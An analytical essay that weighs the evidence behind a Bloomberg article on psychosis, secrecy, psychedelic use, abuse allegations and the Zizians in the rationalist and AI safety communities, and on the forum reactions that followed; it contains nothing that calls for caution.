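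*Occupational Infohazards* gives a long list of causes, including the scenarios people considered at MIRI. They thought it unlikely that anyone would build an AI that tortured vast numbers of people, but they took the possibility into account because the outcome would be so bad. Taylor concluded that it could be very important to imagine herself building such an AI, so that she could avoid doing it. But she wrote that exposure to frightening ideas "was not the main problem". The main problem was that she usually couldn't talk about them, partly because people around her regarded the ideas themselves as dangerous.

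She gave examples of this secrecy in both posts. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, so that nobody with a secret project would have to reveal it. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying that open discussion would make it come sooner. She had spent over a year hearing that a blog post might help destroy the world. In her October post she asked whether anyone should be surprised that she then came to believe she could destroy everything through subtle movements of her own mind.

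She spent most of her social life in the community and had drifted away from old friends and family who didn't see why the work mattered so much, which made it harder to get an outside opinion. When she doubted that AI was close, someone told her she must think she was a better judge of that than Yudkowsky. More people began calling her and her friends crazy, so she became warier of saying what she thought. She was also reading a lot about evil and hell, including a novel by the blogger Scott Alexander with a chapter on hell that she found particularly disturbing.

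Huet kept the scenarios and the drugs from this list but left out the secrecy, which changes the explanation. Taylor attributed the harm mainly to a workplace where people couldn't discuss a frightening idea, while in Huet's version the idea itself causes most of it. An employer could fix the first problem by changing its rules, without changing its views on AI. Huet also left out some of Taylor's caution. Taylor wrote that the scenarios hadn't made a breakdown inevitable and that she was tracing causes rather than assigning blame. She didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

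Taylor's job probably explains the content of her delusions better than it explains why she became psychotic when she did. People with psychosis often draw their delusions from their surroundings, and for two years she had been surrounded by talk of people who might accidentally destroy the world. The timing fits the trip and the sleepless nights better, and Taylor notes that lack of sleep is a common cause of psychosis. Months of stress at work may still have made her more vulnerable. But someone who worked in a bank, took the same drug and lost the same sleep might also have been hospitalized, with delusions about something else.

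Taylor was less critical of debugging than Huet but more worried about who did it to whom. Around MIRI and CFAR, debugging often meant using techniques from CFAR's workshops to find and fix one's own mental habits. Taylor thought most of these techniques were fine and said she had learned a lot from studying her own mind. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she complained that senior people debugged junior ones, who could not debug them in return. Therapists have similar power over their patients, but they normally treat strangers. Taylor had heard that debugging at CFAR got mixed up with disputes that could end in somebody leaving the organisation. She once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. One of CFAR's leaders later said that this was some people's plan, and that CFAR usually accepted people who didn't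 want to change themselves.

### What her former manager disputed

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI and had been Taylor's manager, replied at length under *Occupational Infohazards*. He didn't question her honesty, but many of her claims seemed to him "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He remembered mentioning "hellscapes" only rarely and in passing, mostly when someone else brought up fates worse than death. He said he had never thought about such fates in detail and recommended against doing so. He also considered them unlikely, because a civilisation that could get an AI's goals anywhere near human values could probably get them exactly right.

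Taylor answered that she didn't recall raising the subject herself. She remembered Soares drawing a graph in which an AI that shared human values almost perfectly led to a worse outcome than one that barely shared them. Both memories could be accurate, since a manager may forget a quick sketch that an anxious employee remembers for years.

They also disagreed about the secrecy. Soares said several researchers had wanted to do private work, and that each project's leader could decide how much to reveal. Taylor remembered hearing at a meeting that the rule against asking questions was a decision from above. She had complained about it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

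Another commenter doubted that anyone at MIRI had told Taylor to picture herself building the worst possible AI. Taylor agreed that nobody had specifically suggested it, but said the general direction of the research had implied it, and she edited the post to make this clearer. More than a year later, Huet wrote that the job involved "imagining" torture scenarios, which was slightly more than Taylor still claimed.

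But Soares, the head of the organisation, conceded a point that helps Huet. He had used words like "hellscape" because he wanted to speak frankly in private. He wrote that he had since learned that mentioning large-scale disasters so freely might trigger psychotic episodes in people predisposed to them, and he found this a compelling reason to leave out the most vivid examples. He didn't say that this had happened to Taylor. He also said he had tried to counteract the pressure she felt to adopt his view of the world, and had clearly failed.

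### Scott Alexander's competing account

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, changed how many readers saw Taylor's story with his comment under *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. He wrote that she had left out that she belonged to an informal circle around one man, who thought that ordinary society was corrupt and traumatising and that MIRI and CFAR were no better. He said the circle tried to free people from this society through difficult conversations and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelic drugs. He also said the mix of drugs and paranoia caused many cases of borderline psychosis, which the circle mostly regarded as a success, and occasionally full psychosis, for which it discouraged treatment.

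Alexander believed that most, and maybe all, of the people in Taylor's cluster of breakdowns had been involved either with this circle or with the Zizians, a small group that had turned against MIRI and CFAR. He thought the two organisations mattered mainly because the circle recruited from the people around them. He admitted that he had no hard evidence for all of this, and that as a psychiatrist he was bound to be biased about people who distrusted psychiatry.

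Alexander also disagreed with Taylor about what would have helped her. She had written that people around MIRI and CFAR were told they were crazy if they took certain odd ideas seriously, such as the idea that one person could plant harmful thoughts in another. She contrasted this with Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation, whose members could at least discuss such fears openly. Alexander replied that MIRI was right to be worried and that psychosis is an emergency that needs medical treatment.

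Readers largely sided with him. Taylor's post had a score above 200 before his comment, but by December it had fallen to 61, while his comment stood at 382. Taylor wrote *Occupational Infohazards* partly in response to criticism, especially his, and said so at the start. Huet's article links to that post, so she almost certainly knew that a psychiatrist in the same community had a competing explanation, but she didn't mention it. This is the hardest of her omissions in this passage to defend, because she could have mentioned it in one sentence without naming anybody.

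Taylor answered that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with the man, partly because of a friend who did some teaching at CFAR events. She recalled the friend saying something like "CFAR can't legally recommend that you try" a certain psychedelic, "but...", and couldn't remember the rest. This is weak evidence about CFAR, since the friend wasn't an employee. It is slightly better evidence that psychedelics were common in that social circle, which is all Taylor inferred from it.

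She had also begun to distrust her colleagues before talking with him, and was relieved to find someone who took her worries seriously. They spoke for less than an hour in the week before she went into hospital. The medicine he suggested for her sleep problems made the psychosis worse, but she considered his suggestion a reasonable guess at the time. In response to the charge that the circle discouraged treatment, she pointed out that the friends caring for her had consulted him when they decided on a psychiatric hospital. When a commenter asked, she said she believed he had been in the chat where they decided, but wasn't sure.

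Other people who knew the man and had been psychotic also gave evidence. One said his own episode was in no way caused by the man, and shared a message from October 2017 in which the man asked for details of Taylor's breakdown and wrote, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." The message is hard to reconcile with the idea that he saw clinical psychosis as a success, although it also implies that he had noticed a pattern. A woman wrote that very casual drug use was the main contributor to her psychosis, and that the man had told her off for using drugs that way. A third person's delusions centered on the man, but the two had spoken very little, and this person called him one medium-sized part of a larger story.

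In 2019 Alexander wrote to members of the circle, accusing them of making one man's problems worse and asking them to leave the man alone until he felt better. By Alexander's account, they answered that it was correct to be distressed when you learn how corrupt society is. The man disagreed that the circle had harmed him.

### What each side later conceded

Alexander updated his comment after talking to the circle's central figure. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the rationalist social network, and that the man had influenced some of the people in it. But Alexander now accepted that the man might not have been a central member of that network. Alexander still suspected that the man had unwittingly come up with ideas that others spread, and the man still denied it.

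After looking into the matter further, Alexander wrote that he generally agreed with Taylor's facts about the circle, though not with many of her interpretations. He thought that the man's ideas and the psychedelics might have contributed to her breakdown but were not its single cause. He added that he knew nothing about the climate at MIRI. This position is very different from his first comment, and it is consistent with most of what Taylor said about her job.

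Taylor also corrected some of her claims. In *Occupational Infohazards* she had accused Alexander of treating any talk of demons as a psychiatric emergency, and she added a correction when he explained that he had meant psychosis. She revised several statements about Soares, and accepted that she had been more afraid of MIRI than she needed to be, having imagined one of its executives assassinating her. She still thought Soares and Yudkowsky had each probably contributed more to her psychosis than the circle's central figure had. But she called this guess highly uncertain, and thought blaming individuals made only limited sense when so much depended on the situation they were all in.

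After these concessions, the two disagreed less than the votes suggest. They agreed that several things, including drugs, had contributed, and differed mostly on how much weight to give each. Huet's summary of Taylor fits this fairly well, since it mentions both the drugs and the job, but it omits the secrecy and the possible influence of one particular circle.

### Who was "jailbreaking"?

When the article came out, fenneko objected that the people associated with "jailbreaking" were the Zizians, who had done it while leaving the rationalist community and now strongly opposed it. If fenneko was right, Huet had blamed the rationalists for the habits of people who rejected them.

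The sources support this for the word, but only partly for the practice. Alexander said he had found the term in writings by the Zizians' founder and didn't know whether the man at the centre of the other circle used it. A friend of that man searched old emails from him and didn't find the term. Taylor had heard the man use it only when discussing the Zizians' founder. In *Occupational Infohazards*, she describes the Zizians trying to "jailbreak" themselves and one another, by which they meant escaping social conditioning and acting on their own deepest values. She doesn't mention drugs there.

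However, the activities that Huet put under this label were more widespread. Taylor, who wasn't a Zizian, took psychedelics to repair her own mind, and knew others who recommended them. Her friends discussed "breaking" people to make them see facts they were avoiding, and she remarked that this sounded a bit like jailbreaking. Huet seems to have taken the Zizians' word and applied it to everyone who did something similar, which makes several separate groups look like one. (The drugs in the allegations against Dill are a different matter, because there the accusers said that he used them to pressure his partners.)

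### The two deaths

Huet's wording suggests that the two people who died had psychotic episodes like Taylor's, but *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* doesn't say that. Taylor linked both deaths to efforts at mental self-improvement and to scrupulosity, a tormenting fear of being morally bad. She also wrote that both people were connected with the Zizians, which Huet doesn't mention. Both had posted on LessWrong for years. At least one was abroad at the time, and Taylor corrected her account when a reader pointed this out. Unless Huet meant somebody else, the second death was in 2020, not 2021.

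Taylor suspected that people were concealing how the two had died. The Zizians' founder had made her promise secrecy before telling her about one death, and Taylor noticed that few others discussed it. A critic replied that most people avoid talking about suicide, especially when the person wasn't a public figure, and that a tribute to one of the two had been warmly received on LessWrong. The critic's explanation is simpler, and Taylor's evidence of active concealment mostly concerned the Zizians and Taylor herself, who had asked a friend to keep the story quiet. She later edited her post to say that many of the influences she described were unconscious.

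She also wrote that it is very difficult to investigate the state of mind of someone who has died. The same caution should apply to Huet's passage, which mentions the two deaths right after describing debugging and psychedelics. That order implies a cause that neither Huet nor Taylor could establish.

### How many people broke down?

CatGoddess, the forum critic who wrote that no MIRI researcher had had a psychotic break in about a decade, was wrong, and not only about Taylor. *Occupational Infohazards* reports at least two more cases among former MIRI employees between 2017 and 2021, neither of whom had much contact with the Zizians' founder or with the other circle's central figure. Taylor had left MIRI only months before she broke down, and her delusions were full of its work, though CatGoddess could argue that she was no longer a MIRI researcher. Someone else on the EA Forum thought it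 relevant that all three were former employees, who presumably had less to do with MIRI, which is a fair point about a person who left long ago but doesn't fit Taylor.

If Taylor was right about these two cases, they are also a problem for Alexander's theory. A pseudonymous commenter claimed that at least four people who had worked with MIRI or CFAR had psychotic episodes without having listened to the man's views on corruption. Someone with inside knowledge of CFAR replied that they did not know who these people were.

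In her first post, Taylor counted herself and at least three others who had gone into psychiatric institutions, and a fifth person who became very paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail. She placed these events between 2017 and 2019. Whether five is a lot depends on the size of the group. Suppose, for illustration, that one young adult in 2,000 has a first psychotic episode each year. Over three years, a community of 5,000 would have 7 or 8 cases by chance, so five would be ordinary. Five would be surprising in a community of 1,000, which would have 1 or 2, and extraordinary in a circle of 200, which would probably have none.

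Taylor wrote of "the social circle immediate to" the two organisations, which sounds more like a few hundred people than a few thousand, and for a group that size the number does look high. But she defined the group after she knew about the cases, and it is easy to make the number look high by choosing a small group around five people. She also didn't say that all the hospital stays were for psychosis, and people go into psychiatric hospitals for many other reasons.

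Other rationalists shared her impression. In *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, Lopez was upset by the community's "blasé attitude" to its "high prevalence of psychosis" and thought that its leaders hadn't responded appropriately. Lopez may well be right, but, as with harassment, a list of cases can't show that a rate is high.

### What could have caused them?

Even a high rate wouldn't show the cause, because the scene may have attracted people who were already at greater risk. A friend of the circle's central figure suggested this because the man had once told him that he sought out people who score high on "psychoticism", a personality trait. Alexander eventually came to a similar view, and thought that, at the least, the man was very good at spotting people on the verge of psychosis and then suggested that they take drugs. If so, many of them might have fallen ill anyway, though the drugs could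 still have made things worse.

It is similarly hard to blame one person or workplace. Most of the people in the cluster knew the circle's central figure or the Zizians, but Taylor noted that most or all of them had also talked a lot with one of CFAR's leaders and read a great deal of Yudkowsky. In a scene this small, nearly everyone who breaks down will have known the same people. To single out one of them, an investigator would also have to count the people who knew him and stayed well, and Alexander said there were many. Another commenter had seen the man help several people through crises that ended without disaster, and pointed out that nobody hears about those.

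The drugs are the most plausible shared factor, but medical research doesn't settle their role either. Ecstatic Integration's *What happened to the acid casualties* examines population studies that people cite as proof that psychedelics don't cause mental illness. These studies set aside people who had been depressed as children and miss those who ended up homeless, dead or in psychiatric care, so they could easily overlook the worst outcomes. Other researchers using similar data have reached the opposite conclusion, and the studies' own authors concede that their findings can't explain individual cases. Huber and Evans report in *What are the risks of psychedelics?* that the risk of a fatal overdose from the classic psychedelics appears to be very low. That doesn't settle the question, because a drug that is safe for the body can still be dangerous for someone prone to psychosis.

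Taylor defended her use of psychedelics by pointing to clinical research at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere that had found psychiatric benefits. But such trials normally screen out people with a history of psychosis and supervise everyone else. Somebody who takes a psychedelic at home to fix several deep problems at once, and then doesn't sleep for three nights, has had neither screening nor supervision. The friend who described the man's interest in psychoticism said the man had also recommended cannabis and psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, to him. The friend had a history of psychiatric problems and always refused.

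## Did belief in an AI catastrophe make the harm worse?

Huet thought so. In her account, people who believed that AI might soon end the world lost the ability to care about much else, and "opportunists used the prospect of impending doom to excuse vile acts of abuse". She doesn't set this out as a formal argument, but it contains five separate claims:

1. Compared with human extinction, any other wrong looks small.
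2. A complaint against a useful man may harm the cause, so people discourage it.
3. People defer to high-status members who believe in the cause.
4. People discount the moral rules of outsiders.
5. People drop the friends and plans that would have kept them in touch with the rest of the world.

Any of these could be true even if the others were false. Huet has much better evidence for some than for others, and several would apply just as well to a cause other than AI.

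### How the belief might do harm

Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist, gave Huet her best evidence that fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. He met the rationalists in 2013, while working on a math doctorate at Berkeley. Once he took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years, he dropped out, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from friends who weren't devoted to preventing it. He told Huet that you can get people to do "all sorts of crazy stuff" by convincing them that it will help prevent the end of the world.

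Yuan gave up a doctorate for the belief, so he is a good witness to what it did to him. But he describes neglecting his own life, and Huet doesn't quote him on any woman's complaint. She goes directly from his inability to care to the mistreatment of women. Joseph's story connects the two, because her peers told her that male leaders' alleged misconduct was minor compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse.

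If a man's research lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, it saves about eight lives on average, given a world population of about eight billion and not counting future generations. Someone who trusts this calculation may conclude that one woman's complaint shouldn't interfere with his work.

That calculation leaves out too much, though. Joseph is an AI researcher herself, and the anonymous woman who described retaliation had job offers and conference talks in AI, so the field also loses work when it drives such women away. Keeping a man out of parties and conferences needn't stop his research either. Anyone who wanted as much good AI safety work as possible would have strong reasons to act on complaints. So the belief probably gave Joseph's peers a respectable reason to avoid a fight with important men, and they weren't following it to its conclusion.

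In the accounts Huet printed, none of the accused men uses the threat from AI as an excuse, although the word "opportunists" suggests that they did. The man at dinner with Joseph talked about passing on knowledge, and the men at Gopalakrishnan's meetups talked about monogamy. AI comes up only in how other people responded to allegations, so Huet's evidence supports a claim about bystanders much better than one about abusers.

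Even the bystanders had many reasons that had nothing to do with AI. The mediator in Shen's story worried about a man's career and the community, as a mediator in a church or a university department might. Only the anonymous woman recalled people saying that allegations held back AI safety.

The best written evidence is the email in which CFAR's panel largely cleared Dill and described him as "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy". The panel's job was to decide who could safely attend events, but it justified its decision partly by how useful he was. The panel wrote the email at the time, for its own community, so it is more reliable than anyone's memory of a conversation. But the phrases Huet quotes don't mention AI, and any organisation with a mission could make the same mistake.

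Hesketh-Rowe, the former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, suggested why status might matter more in AI safety than elsewhere. She never understood how anyone could tell that their work was making AI safer, whereas a malaria charity can count nets and deaths. If nobody can measure progress, a researcher's importance depends largely on what other important people think of him, and his friends can call him indispensable with little risk of being proved wrong.

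That is plausible, but Hesketh-Rowe was explaining why people agreed about research priorities. She said that agreeing with the right people put you in "the cool kids group". Huet gives no example of someone deferring to a leader over an allegation of abuse.

Huet also wrote that many members thought their superior reasoning had made the moral codes of "NPCs" obsolete. She doesn't attribute this to anyone in particular. Her clearest example is the man who defended sex between adults and a girl of 12, and the lectures on monogamy are a much milder one. Someone could hold either view without having thought about AI. Both examples suggest that the men were confident their reasoning had freed them from ordinary rules. That is a different problem from fear of extinction, even if the two often went together in this scene.

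The evidence is firmer that people cut their ties outside the scene. Yuan did, and so did Taylor before her illness. A woman in that position who accuses a man from the scene may put her friends, home and work at risk at once. Her friends can't easily get an outside opinion if everyone they would ask knows him.

### The paper clip comparison

The article ends by comparing AI safety researchers to the paper clip maximizer, an imaginary AI that sacrifices everything else to make paper clips. The AI isn't hostile to people, but its goal gives it no reason to spare them. Huet wrote that few researchers notice the same tunnel vision in their own community, and that the damage already done "won't matter" to them because saving the world is their paper clip.

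Huet offers an image rather than an argument, with no new evidence, and she predicts how a large number of unnamed people will feel. The image does illustrate well that neglect doesn't require malice. Joseph's peers could have dismissed the stories without disliking women, or even liking the men.

The comparison fails in other ways. The imaginary AI destroys things because doing so produces more paper clips, whereas driving women out of AI research doesn't make AI safer. The outcry over Dill shamed CFAR into changing course, but nobody could do that to the AI. People can also take AI very seriously and still care how others treat women. The argument about AI drew Joseph into the field as a teenager, and she still works in it while trying to build a healthier research environment.

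### Does an ordinary rate need a special cause?

A LessWrong commenter made the more basic objection that if rationalists are no worse than the population they mostly come from, it makes no sense to explain their bad behaviour by something peculiar to them, such as tunnel vision about AI. Nobody has shown that abuse was unusually common in this scene, so Huet may have been explaining a difference that doesn't exist.

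The commenter's logic goes slightly too far. Two towns can have the same rate of lung cancer because one has many smokers and the other has an asbestos factory, and the second town should still close the factory. Rationalists might similarly have some habits that reduce abuse and others that increase it. But the commenter is right about the burden of proof. Abuse happens everywhere, and if the rate among rationalists was ordinary, the usual causes may be enough to explain it.

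Others in the discussion answered that how people handle a complaint matters whatever the rate of abuse. One wrote that an organisation can either clamp down on an abuse of power or cover it up to protect its reputation, and asked whether it mattered if more children suffered abuse inside the Catholic Church than outside it. Another pointed out that the women had heard justifications drawn from rationalist ideas. A general rate of abuse can't explain why people chose those justifications.

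This reply saves part of Huet's argument, because belief in an AI catastrophe could explain why people dismissed a complaint even if it did nothing to cause the original act. But universities, churches and film studios have also protected useful men from complaints, without any such belief. To show that the belief made the response worse, Huet would have to find a similar scene without it that treated women's complaints better, and she doesn't attempt this.

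She can show that some people gave AI as their reason for not listening. Without it, a few might have listened, but others would probably have found a different reason, as the mediator did.

### Explanations that don't need AI

One commenter in *abuse in lesswrong and rationalist communities in bloomberg*, the EA Forum's discussion of the article, compared these communities with Hollywood and recommended *Citadels of Pride*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's book about sexual abuse and the institutions that tolerate it. She saw the same conditions in both: work and private life blur together, powerful men control the money, people who speak up suffer for it, and there is no good way to report a problem. Hollywood has no shared belief in a coming catastrophe, so these conditions can evidently do a lot of harm without one.

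The table gives a rough idea of which parts of the women's accounts each explanation could cover.

| Explanation | Unwanted advances | High cost of complaining | People citing AI as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small social world, with work and private life mixed | Partly | Yes | No |
| Few women | Yes | Partly | No |
| Youth and large age gaps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Money and jobs in few hands | Partly | Yes | No |
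| Belief in an AI catastrophe | Not directly | Partly | Yes |

A shortage of women can raise each woman's risk and may leave her with fewer allies if she complains, but it otherwise explains much less about what happens after a complaint.

Youth helps to explain both. Joseph was 22 at the dinner, and Dill's accusers were 19 during the relationships. People that age have little money or reputation to fall back on, and less experience of what is normal at work. The commenter who recommended Nussbaum's book had been in effective altruism as a teenager herself. She remembered little discussion of boundaries, healthy relationships or listening to one's gut. (She didn't think culture and procedures were the whole story, and wanted people to examine the ideology too.)

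Silicon Valley money could have made the pressure worse, because a founder or investor can offer a young researcher far more than an ordinary acquaintance can. Joseph had agreed to that dinner partly because of the man's connection to a billionaire. Money could have the same effect in a startup scene with no interest in AI safety.

These explanations cover most of what the women described, but they are partly tied to the belief. People moved to Berkeley and into group houses partly because they thought the work was urgent. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI grew after its leaders became convinced of the danger. The belief may have done most of its damage indirectly, by creating a small community where a few people had great influence. That would also explain why so few of the excuses Huet reports mention AI.

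### What Brennan found in the high-demand groups

The most detailed later evidence comes from Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with small groups in or near the rationalist community, including Leverage Research, the Zizians and Black Lotus, a camp that Dill led at the Burning Man festival. Brennan also spoke to people familiar with the community's early years.

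Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. These relationships probably produced franker answers than Huet could have got, but may also have made Brennan kinder to the wider community, which the article describes as "remarkably functional".

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the core of the trouble. Brennan contrasts them with many academics, who treat a group's beliefs as secondary and blame threats, lack of sleep and isolation. The interviewees support Huet's general approach on this question, but most of the beliefs they described weren't about AI.

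At Leverage, researchers tried to build a complete theory of psychology. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through subtle signals, and they called these processes "demons". The term began as a metaphor, but many came to believe the occult could really influence the mind. Eventually they had to work around one another's beliefs in demons and magic even to decide whose turn it was to pick up the groceries.

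At Black Lotus, Dill taught that people act from hidden selfish motives, according to Brennan. One interviewee considered this a worse harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anyone again. Brennan also heard how Dill dealt with objections. He would ask several followers to speak to the person who had objected, and if three of them thought he was in the wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth. (Dill didn't respond to Huet, and the colleague who defended him in 2026 gave no detailed answer to the accusations.)

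Dill also convinced some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. They concluded that his recovery was worth almost any amount of time, money or emotional effort. The same reasoning could protect an AI researcher, although here it didn't depend on AI. The reasoning is that an enormous future benefit that nobody can check outweighs a harm to someone in the present.

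AI does come into Brennan's account, but it affects a different kind of person. Many rationalists expect AI to cause human extinction unless somebody makes a heroic effort to prevent it, but many of them lack the skills or mental health to help. Some attach themselves to any project that looks useful. Others spend hours analysing their own psychology in the hope of becoming useful, and the unlucky ones end up in a harmful group.

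Huet's article is about researchers whose work seemed too important to lose. Brennan describes people on the edge of the scene who are desperate because they have no such work. Belief in an AI catastrophe could cause both problems, but they need different solutions, since a better complaints process at an AI lab would not help somebody who never got a job there. Brennan recommends telling newcomers honestly how likely they are to get a job in AI safety, and not treating their lives as pointless if they don't.

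The belief can also help people, as it did Mike Blume, one of Brennan's interviewees. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He would get himself out of bed by thinking that the entire future depended on his learning to program. He learned, his mood improved, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. In retrospect, he thought nobody could keep up that intensity forever.

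Brennan thinks the difference lay largely in how groups spent their days. Members of the healthier groups learned to drive, got jobs or wrote things for other people to read. Members of the harmful groups talked for hours about one another's psychology, and one person recalled tense ten-hour conversations about what it meant to have eaten the last chip. Even inside Leverage, the people developing a cryptocurrency did better than those who spent their time examining one another's minds.

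Isolation made the harm worse, and Brennan's findings about it fit both Huet's account and the explanations that don't involve AI. Leverage's researchers lived together, mostly dated one another, and relied on the organisation to provide meals and transport and to handle their post. Its research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups couldn't see what was going wrong in the others. Other rationalists sometimes added to the isolation by making Leverage staff defend their employer at parties, so the staff went to fewer of them.

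Hesketh-Rowe was Leverage's chief operating officer when Huet quoted her on herd mentality. Brennan doesn't connect her with any of the harm at Leverage, and working there may have helped her understand such pressures. But Huet doesn't mention Leverage's history when quoting Hesketh-Rowe, although a former member had described it publicly in 2021. Readers who knew that history might have wondered whether Hesketh-Rowe was comparing effective altruism with something better.

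Brennan's ten interviews can't show that such groups are more common among rationalists than elsewhere. One interviewee suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", and Brennan leaves that question open.

The study also isn't mainly about sexual misconduct. CFAR fares fairly well in it, because it mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help. Yet CFAR also let Dill stay after a former partner complained, so a group can be healthy in its daily work and still handle an accusation badly.

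### The Zizians

The case of the Zizians, a small breakaway group, is far more violent than anything in Huet's article, but it fits her argument less well than it first seems to. The group was allegedly involved in six deaths, three in 2022 and three in 2025. In November 2022, some members allegedly attacked their landlord with a sword in Vallejo, California, during a dispute over unpaid rent. He survived and shot one of them dead. Weeks later, a married couple died of gunshot wounds at their home in Pennsylvania. In June 2026, prosecutors charged their daughter, a friend of the group's alleged leader, with murder.

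In January 2025, somebody stabbed the landlord to death before he could testify about the first attack. Three days later, a gunfight during a traffic stop in Vermont killed a Border Patrol agent and an associate of the group. These cases are still in court, and the trial over the 2022 attack is due to start in January 2027. The alleged leader will represent herself in a federal gun case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

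In an early 2025 newsletter essay about the group, the journalist Max Read traced its break with the rationalists partly to AI. The alleged leader had moved to the Bay Area in 2016, hoping to work on AI safety. A senior person at CFAR told her that she would probably be "net negative" for the cause, doing it more harm than good. By 2019 she had turned against MIRI and CFAR, and that November she and three others barricaded the entrance to a CFAR reunion. Her experience resembles Brennan's description of people who believe the world is in danger and can't find a way to help.

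Belief in an AI catastrophe doesn't explain the killings, though. Brennan blames the Zizians' unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which they should always escalate when threatened. The man accused of killing the landlord seems to have had little contact with the alleged leader beyond reading her blog. Brennan takes this as evidence that ideas led to the violence more than group pressure did.

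The evidence for this theory is mixed. Read found a similar rule, never to surrender, on a website warning about the Zizians, but could not find it stated specifically in the alleged leader's own writing. Brennan relied on interviews and personal experience, but the group has no former members to ask, and Brennan concedes that any account of its inner workings is speculative.

One of Brennan's interviewees, who was familiar with the Zizians, said that enormous stakes make small things seem very big, and also make big things seem about the same size as small ones. A gunfight with the police can then feel no more extraordinary than an argument about who washed the dishes. This complicates Huet's argument, which describes only how people dismiss a serious wrong because something worse is coming. The Zizians seem to have treated ordinary disputes as moral emergencies. If the same sense of importance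 can lead one person to ignore abuse and another to see a rent dispute as a war, the belief alone isn't enough to predict what someone will do.

Read puts less weight on AI than on rationalists' willingness to follow an argument wherever it leads. In his view, the movement attracts people who feel inadequate and want to improve themselves, then discourages them from rejecting an idea just because it "sounds nuts". High stakes are one part of his explanation, along with self-experimentation and too much openness. He compares the result to older Californian movements that won devoted followers without AI, such as Scientology and the 1970s self-improvement programme est.

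Brennan is more reluctant to blame this openness, because it also led rationalists to take Covid-19 and AI seriously before most people did. Read calls the reporting on sexual misconduct among rationalists credible, but he quotes Huet's article as his evidence, so his essay doesn't independently confirm it.

The killings are also weak evidence of how ordinary rationalists treated women who complained. The Zizians had broken with MIRI and CFAR years earlier, and other rationalists had set up a website to warn people away from them.

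### Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question

Huet herself wrote that the abuse doesn't make AI safety any less important. She is right, because the behaviour of an AI system doesn't depend on the morals of the people who first worried about it. But even if the danger is real, it gives nobody a reason to ignore an assault.

In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a personal essay from September 2026, Duncan argues that the community's history matters now that people who came out of it are asking the public to trust them on AI. If someone wants influence over AI because of their good judgement, it is fair to ask how they judged men like Dill. But their arguments about the technology don't depend on their character, and outsiders can check many of those arguments without trusting anyone in Berkeley.

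In 2023 Huet described the kind of AI these researchers feared as "a ways off". METR, a group that tests AI models, has since found that the length of the tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly. Huet predicted that the stakes would feel higher to AI safety researchers as AI improved. If she was right, the excuse Joseph heard from her peers has become more tempting, and many more people now work in places where they could use it.

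## Did the community's forums play the allegations down?

Much of Huet's evidence that people dismissed complaints comes from private conversations, which outsiders can't check. The reaction to her article on LessWrong and the EA Forum was public. But it is a slightly different kind of evidence, because many of the forum users were responding to a magazine feature about people they had never met, while Joseph's peers were talking about leaders of their own scene.

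On the day of publication, a user posted long excerpts on LessWrong, called the allegations damning, and predicted that the forum would respond with "minimization and denial". The thread drew 72 comments. titotal, who followed the argument from the EA Forum, wrote that LessWrong readers had voted the post down to zero, and called the downvoting "completely unwarranted".

One EA Forum commenter defended the votes because a low score makes a post harder to find. The commenter wrote that LessWrong users had discussed these events at length when they first became known, and that a hostile journalist shouldn't be able to make a forum "talk for weeks about nothing" by bringing them up again. That may be how it looked to longtime members, but newer readers would have missed the earlier discussions, and some of the women's accounts had never been public before.

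The votes don't show what readers thought of the women, because some people probably voted against the article and others against a poster who had accused them of denial before they replied. By predicting denial, the poster also put critics in an awkward position, since anyone who pointed out a real mistake in the article would seem to prove the poster right.

### Corrections and dismissals on LessWrong

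Some replies corrected the article without doubting the women. ChristianKl, for example, complained that Huet had not mentioned the bans against one man, but didn't deny that the man had done anything wrong. David Kristoffersson thought the article was unfair but wrote that the victims should come first.

Vaniver, the moderator who had announced LessWrong's ban on Dill, answered the poster's charge by citing two actions. Vaniver had encouraged Jessica Taylor to publish one of her posts about MIRI, and had banned the only accused man named in the excerpts. Vaniver asked whether that was minimisation or denial, and added that a website could accept contributions from people who shouldn't be allowed near others, much as the original Oxford English Dictionary accepted letters from a murderer in an asylum.

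This is a good answer about Taylor and Dill. But Vaniver read only the excerpts, having chosen not to click through to the article. Even the excerpts included the accusations by Joseph, Pang and the anonymous woman, and Vaniver passed over all three by discussing only the named man.

Other replies were closer to what the poster had predicted. A user called lc argued that denial is the right response to slander. That is defensible if lc meant the article's picture of the community, but if lc also meant the women's accusations, it assumes that they were lying, which nobody had shown. Ben Pace wrote that he would skip the article, which is a judgement on Huet's work and doesn't address the accusations.

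In the harshest exchange, one user suggested that even if the article was unfair and abuse was no more common than elsewhere, the community should still look into it and aim to do much better than average. Another replied sarcastically that the Democratic National Committee should then investigate its own staff for child trafficking, a reference to a baseless internet rumour. This user thought an inquiry would waste effort and make the accusations look credible whatever it found.

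A third user pointed out that the comparison was flawed because the trafficking story came from outsiders who wanted to hurt the party, whereas Huet's sources were women who had joined this scene because they admired its ideas, and they were describing their own experiences. Treating the two alike dismisses the women, even if the argument is nominally about journalism. The user who had made the proposal still thought a discreet investigation might be possible.

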